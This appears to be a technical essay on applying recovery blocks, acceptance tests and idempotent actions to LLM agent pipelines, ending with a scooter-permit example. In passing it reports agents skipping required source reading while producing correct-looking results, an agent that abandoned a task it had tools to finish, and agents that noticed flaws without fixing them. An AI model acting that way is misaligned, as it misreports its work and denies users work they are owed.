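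Some tasks for language models have an equally simple backup:

| Model's task | Simple alternate | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Make an existing function faster | Keep the existing function | The extra speed |
| Send a support request to the right team | Put it in a general queue | A quicker reply |
| Answer a question from a manual | Show the passages that a keyword search finds | A direct answer |
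| Add a new feature to a program | Leave the program unchanged | The whole feature |
| Give advice on an unusual legal problem | None, so a person has to do it | Speed and low cost |

The backup is most valuable when a plain result is still useful. Leaving a program unchanged is safe, but it doesn't give customers a feature they need. Nobody has a simple program that can do the last task in the table.

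A person is often the most independent alternate available. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) gives examples of facial expressions that every image classifier in a group labelled wrongly but the researchers labelled easily. People can also ask what an ambiguous request means. A person is less independent if they start from the model's failed answer or rely on the same outdated document the model used. The person is another alternate if their work returns to the block and passes the test. If the block instead reports failure and hands the task over to them, it has taken the error exit.

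The scooter briefing shows how a simple program can help with an open-ended task. A few lines of code could copy every sentence of the regulation that contains a date, a time limit or an amount of money. The result would be dull and might leave out important rules that contain no numbers. But it would include the requirement to apply within 90 days, which the well-written briefing omitted.

The acceptance test for the briefing would reject this list because it has no sections on duties, dates and penalties. Every alternate in a recovery block has to pass the same test, so the designer would have to relax the test to accept the list as an alternate, and the relaxed test would also accept worse briefings from the model. The program could instead produce the list after the error exit, with a warning that it is not the briefing the owner asked for.

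## Where should tests go in a long agent pipeline?

A recovery block tests one result, but a long agent run produces many results that depend on one another. Its designer also has to decide which results to test and how far back the system should go when a test fails. The original scheme allowed for this by letting programmers nest recovery blocks inside one another.

### Blocks inside blocks

Suppose an agent has to write a report on five competing firms. The primary alternate researches each firm on the web and then writes the report. The research on each firm is an inner recovery block with its own test and alternates, such as a second search with different terms. If every alternate for the fourth firm fails, that inner block takes its error exit. Melliar-Smith treats this as a failure of the alternate that contains the inner block. The outer block therefore restores the state from before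 the research began and starts its second alternate, which might use a commercial database.

This also deletes the sound research on the first three firms. A designer can avoid this loss by giving each inner block a last alternate that enters "no reliable data" with a warning, provided the outer test accepts a report with such a gap.

Errors that the inner tests miss reach the outer block with no warning. Melliar-Smith's rule that *b* × *M* must stay below 1 comes from a formula for how these errors build up. Let *f* be the probability that an alternate's own code introduces an error, and let *E*(inner) be the chance of an undetected error from each of its *M* inner blocks. When errors are rare, their probabilities roughly add up, so the outer block's rate of undetected errors is:

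*E*(outer) = *b*(*f* + *M* × *E*(inner))

An innermost block has no others inside it, so its rate of undetected errors is just *bf*. With *M* = 5 and *f* = 1%, three levels of blocks give these rates:

| Miss rate (*b*) | Innermost block | Middle block | Outermost block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.175% |
| 30% | 0.30% | 0.75% | 1.43% |

Each level multiplies the errors it receives by *bM*. With a 10% miss rate, the error rate would never exceed 0.2%, however many levels were added, but with a 30% miss rate, a fourth level would raise it to 2.4%.

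Even the weaker tests are much better than none. The three levels contain 31 pieces of code (1 + 5 + 25), so without any tests about 27% of the final results would be wrong. A single test on the outermost block would let through wrong results about 2.7% of the time with a 10% miss rate and 8% of the time with a 30% miss rate, even before any retries. These rates are about 15 and 6 times those in the table.

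Melliar-Smith's formula assumes that errors are rare, but a language model may get one step in five wrong. Retries then become common, and the approximation becomes inaccurate. With *f* = 20% and unlimited retries, an exact calculation gives undetected error rates of 2.4%, 4.0% and 5.0% for the three levels when the miss rate is 10%, and 7%, 19% and 44% when it is 30%. A test that works tolerably well on conventional code could therefore leave almost half of an agent's final results wrong.

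The formula also leaves out false rejections. If each of the 31 tests rejects 5% of correct results, only 20% of faultless runs will finish without a retry. Usually these retries just waste time and money. But if an inner test rejects every correct answer, as the sum test did with the sorted decimals, the inner block takes its error exit and the outer block discards everything else its alternate has done.

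Tests at every level miss faults that they share with the alternates. If 0.1% of the pieces of code produce such an error, about 3% of the final results will be wrong, compared with 0.175% in the table.

### One test at the end or one after every step

Many agent pipelines are chains in which each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose a chain has ten steps and the second goes wrong. If a test catches the error right after the second step, only that step has to be repeated. If the only test is at the end, the pipeline has to repeat nine steps, or all ten if no one can tell where the error began.

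Ten tests spread through a pipeline take more compute to run than a single test at the end. They also reject more correct runs. If each test independently rejects 5% of correct results, about 40% of correct runs will have at least one false rejection, compared with 5% for a single final test.

A final test also shows only the result. In Jarmak's example, a planning error leads to four visible defects, and repairing them one by one leaves the bad plan in place.

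An agent can also reach a correct result in an unacceptable way. In the experiments on recovery advice, Gupta required agents to read source files, create an issue and a report on the software-development platform GitLab, and verify them. Of the 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 ended with the right files and issues but did not meet all the requirements. In 311 of these, the agent skipped required reading. The prompt supplied the text to enter, so the finished work looked the same whether or not the agent had read the sources.

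Testing each step separately can miss errors in how the steps fit together. For example, one agent might report a price in euros and the next might read it as dollars, although each does its own job correctly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that checks on components cannot replace a check on the whole system.

A chain without intermediate tests can also hide weak evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found anything substantial. A final test that checks only the format would accept that forecast.

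An intermediate test is most valuable when many later steps use the result, or when the next step uses a lot of resources or cannot be undone. It is also useful where errors are unusually easy to recognise. Handoffs between agents are a good place for simple checks written in code. For example, *Maat* (2026) uses fixed rules at each handoff to check that required fields are present and that names and other details stay consistent.

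The program that runs the pipeline should call these tests itself. In the 1990 experiment, some good checks were useless because the program being checked skipped them on the inputs that mattered. An agent that chooses its own next step can skip a test in the same way.

### How often verification is the problem

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems. It examined seven software frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts. Its classification, MAST, divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification of the task. A later version covers 1,642 runs labelled by a language model.

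According to the summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), the frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of the time, and the labelling model was 94% accurate compared with the human experts.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 23.5% of failures to the verification group, including 8.2% to missing or incomplete verification and 9.1% to incorrect verification. It presents these as results from its own agents, but it may be repeating numbers from Cemri and colleagues, since both report 44.2% for system design. *Maat* warns that the percentages differ between revisions of MAST.

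The 17.3% probably understates how many failures a better test could prevent. A failure caused by an agent misreading its task belongs in the first group, even if a competent final test would have rejected the result. Cemri and colleagues also tried adding a check of the high-level objective. Meiklejohn reports that this improved results by 15.6%.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) draws on 1,196 failures from public bug reports and code changes on GitHub and 397 from research papers. About 63% of the GitHub failures were of types that MAST does not include. The papers mostly described problems with planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub failures clustered where agents carry out actions and often involved tools or outside services.

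This does not mean that tool failures are more common than bad reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may reflect what people notice and report. People usually report crashes, but they may not notice or report a plausible wrong answer.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found almost the opposite. It examined 800 analyses of agents' work on research tasks and attributed only 7.9% of the problems to engineering. The most common problem, found in 660 of the 800 analyses (82.5%), was that the agent noticed a flaw and did not correct it. Failing to stop work that had a critical flaw was also among the five most common problems.

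These agents had detected errors, but nothing changed as a result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this "detection without consequence" and lists it as a separate kind of failure. An acceptance test has to control what happens next. Jarmak likewise distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from an effective gate, which stops the work.

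Such counts depend on the annotator. *MASIF* (2026) used a model judge to look for what it calls implicit failures in 1,828 runs. Two people then audited 45 of the runs and found 21 more failures in 11 of those runs.

### Deliberately breaking the tools

Failure studies classify the errors that happen to occur. Researchers can learn more about a particular error by causing it themselves, a method called fault injection. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* used it on 24 tasks that involved tools such as a file system and a travel booking service. For example, the researcher changed a number by 20–60% or removed an item from a list so that a tool returned a wrong value in the right format.

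The agents in these trials would make a poor test of tool results, because they missed about 41% of wrong values and rejected about 27% of correct ones. If one result in 20 were wrong, only about one in ten of their rejections would be correct. With a miss rate of 41%, three inner blocks are enough to bring *bM* above 1.

Models trained to reason at length had about the same recovery rate as ordinary models from the same families. They noticed failures less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

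*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* recommends validating a value when it enters the agent's context, because a test of the final state would have missed many of the wrong values. After a tool returned a wrong value, the agent's run ended in the same state as a separate run without faults 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% for two runs without faults. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance may leave the account untouched but tell the user the wrong number. A range check when the value enters, or a second query to another source, could catch some errors before the agent uses them.

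Gupta's experiments show why general advice is a poor substitute for a rule in the program. In the main experiment, one model, GPT-4o mini, did worse with advice than with a neutral reminder. All 20 cases in which only the agent with the reminder succeeded involved a temporary limit on requests. The agent with the advice still had six tools but called none of them and reported that the task was incomplete. It may have given up because the advice ended with an instruction to report an incomplete task if any step remained blocked. In a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, advice led to 17 losses and no wins.

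In an earlier experiment on request limits, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 21 of 48 runs with the basic setup and in 46 with one automatic retry. It also met them in 46 runs with a neutral reminder, so the agent did not need instructions on how to recover.

Gupta also tested a fault in the verification itself. The agent received a message saying its work had passed, although no check had run. With the basic setup, GPT-4o mini met the full requirements in 1 of 24 runs. When the program compared the message with its own record of what had run and gave the agent another turn, 23 succeeded. A pipeline should therefore get the verdict directly from the test and confirm that the test examined the current version of the work.

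### Nothing leaves the block before the test

A recovery block can safely try again only if the failed attempt had no effect outside the block. Melliar-Smith requires each block to be atomic, meaning that no other part of the system can use its result until the result has passed the test. For an agent, this means preparing an action separately from carrying it out. The agent can draft an email, but the program sends it only after the draft passes. The agent can also edit a copy of a database instead of the original.

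The action itself can still be interrupted. Suppose the program sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. Trying again may pay the bill twice, while assuming the payment succeeded may leave it unpaid.

Jarmak says engineers cannot close this gap. They can prepare for it by having the program first record the action it is about to take and a unique identifier. If the program crashes, its replacement finds the record and sends the request again with the same identifier. The bank can then recognise the repeat and return the original result.

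Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much such precautions help. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Xu carried out the actions proposed in 96 recorded model responses and interrupted the process in various ways. The system receiving the actions kept a separate record of what happened.

In 200 trials in which the program crashed after the action or received the same request twice, each of three simpler designs repeated the action 117 times, while the full design never repeated it. The full design wrote each action in a permanent log, attached an identifier that the receiving system used to reject repeats, and, after a crash, queried that system to find out what had happened.

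When Xu switched off only this last part, the system still did not repeat any actions. But in all 100 trials in which a crash followed the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the case of a payment, the identifier prevents a duplicate, but someone has to check with the bank to find out whether it received the original.

Some requests are safe to repeat because of how they are written. In further trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket update, but they never repeated a change that depended on the case's previous status. The first request had already changed the status, so the receiving system rejected the second. "Pay this invoice if it is unpaid" is therefore safer than "pay this invoice", as long as the receiving system checks the condition.

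The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu deliberately caused errors in saving the evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The study has not been peer reviewed and used only 24 cases on single machines, with a receiving system that Xu controlled. A real service may not accept identifiers or answer queries about earlier requests.

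Engineers can test a pipeline by deliberately stopping it. Jarmak recommends doing this at five points, from before the work starts to after the system has recorded its completion. The most revealing point is just after the outside action, before the program has recorded it.

### Agents that share their work

If a test rejects one agent's work after other agents have used it, those agents have to be restored too. Suppose a research agent writes a wrong sales figure in a shared file. A writing agent copies it into a draft, and a planning agent uses the draft to set a budget. If a test then rejects the research, restoring the shared file leaves the wrong figure in the draft and the budget. The writing agent has to go back to a point before it read the file, and the planning agent to a point before it read the draft. Any other agent that used work they produced after those points has to go back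 too.

This chain of restorations is called the domino effect. The naval command system prevented it with shared recovery points, and the general form of this arrangement is called a conversation. The members of a conversation save their states, exchange information only with one another, and leave together once their work has passed its acceptance tests. If any member fails, they all return to their saved states.

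For the three agents, a conversation could be a folder that nobody else reads. A test would check the sales figure, the draft and the budget together before the program copied them anywhere else. If the test failed, the program would delete the folder's contents and restore all three agents to their earlier states. This would include removing the failed work from their message histories, because an agent is not fully restored if the wrong figure is still in its history.

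Melliar-Smith saw another advantage in conversations, which is that the second attempt can coordinate the agents in a completely different way, since no old messages have to remain valid. For example, one agent could do all three jobs. But conversations impose a strict structure on the program, and agents that finish early have to wait for the others before anyone can use their work.

Without planned conversations, the system has to keep track of which agent used what. Melliar-Smith considered adding this information to every message, which makes messages longer but recovery faster than working out the dependencies only after a failure. Simcox preferred planned groups because an unplanned restoration could disable much of the system in a way the designer cannot control.

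A conversation among agents still needs an acceptance test, and their agreement is a poor one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of agents failed partly because they agreed too early or ignored corrections. The test should therefore compare the sales figure with the original accounts.

### A pipeline with four steps

The scooter firm now has to apply for its permit. Suppose the city charges €50 per scooter, does not give refunds and does not let applicants withdraw an application. An agent could handle the work in four steps:

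| Step | Recovery point | Acceptance test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the regulation and the firm's fleet list | An empty folder | Code confirms that the regulation matches the city's current version and that the fleet list is complete and readable | Download the documents again, then ask the owner |
| 2. Fill in the application | The documents from step 1 | Code checks the required fields and compares the number of scooters with the fleet list; a model judge reads the written answers | Try a different model, then ask the owner to fill it in |
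| 3. Prepare the submission and payment without sending them | The application from step 2 | Code recalculates the fee and checks the deadline; the owner approves the final version | Prepare them again, then take the error exit |
| 4. Submit the application and pay | None, because the action is irreversible | Code looks up the application and payment on the city's website | Find out what happened before sending anything again |

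The first three steps are recovery blocks inside a larger block, which has its own recovery point before step 1. Most of the early tests use code, so they run quickly. The owner's approval takes more time, so it comes just before the irreversible action, when the owner can review the complete application.

Suppose the firm owns 30 scooters, but its fleet list leaves out two that it bought last week. The list passes the test in step 1. The application copies the number 28 from the list, so it passes the test in step 2. In step 3, the code calculates a fee of €1,400, which is correct for 28 scooters, but the owner notices the missing two and rejects the submission.

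Preparing the submission again will give the same result, because the error is in the documents from step 1. Step 3 therefore takes its error exit, and the larger block returns to its own recovery point and runs its second alternate, which asks the owner for the number of scooters before starting the application. Restoring only the state from just before step 3 would have kept the wrong number.

The corrected application passes, and the program records an application number and the €1,500 fee before submitting the application and payment. The connection then fails before a reply arrives. The program looks up the number on the city's website and finds the application but no payment. The payment may still be on its way, so the program checks with the bank. If the bank confirms that it never received the request, the program can send the payment again with the same identifier. If the bank cannot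 tell whether it received the request, the program should stop and leave the owner to call the city.
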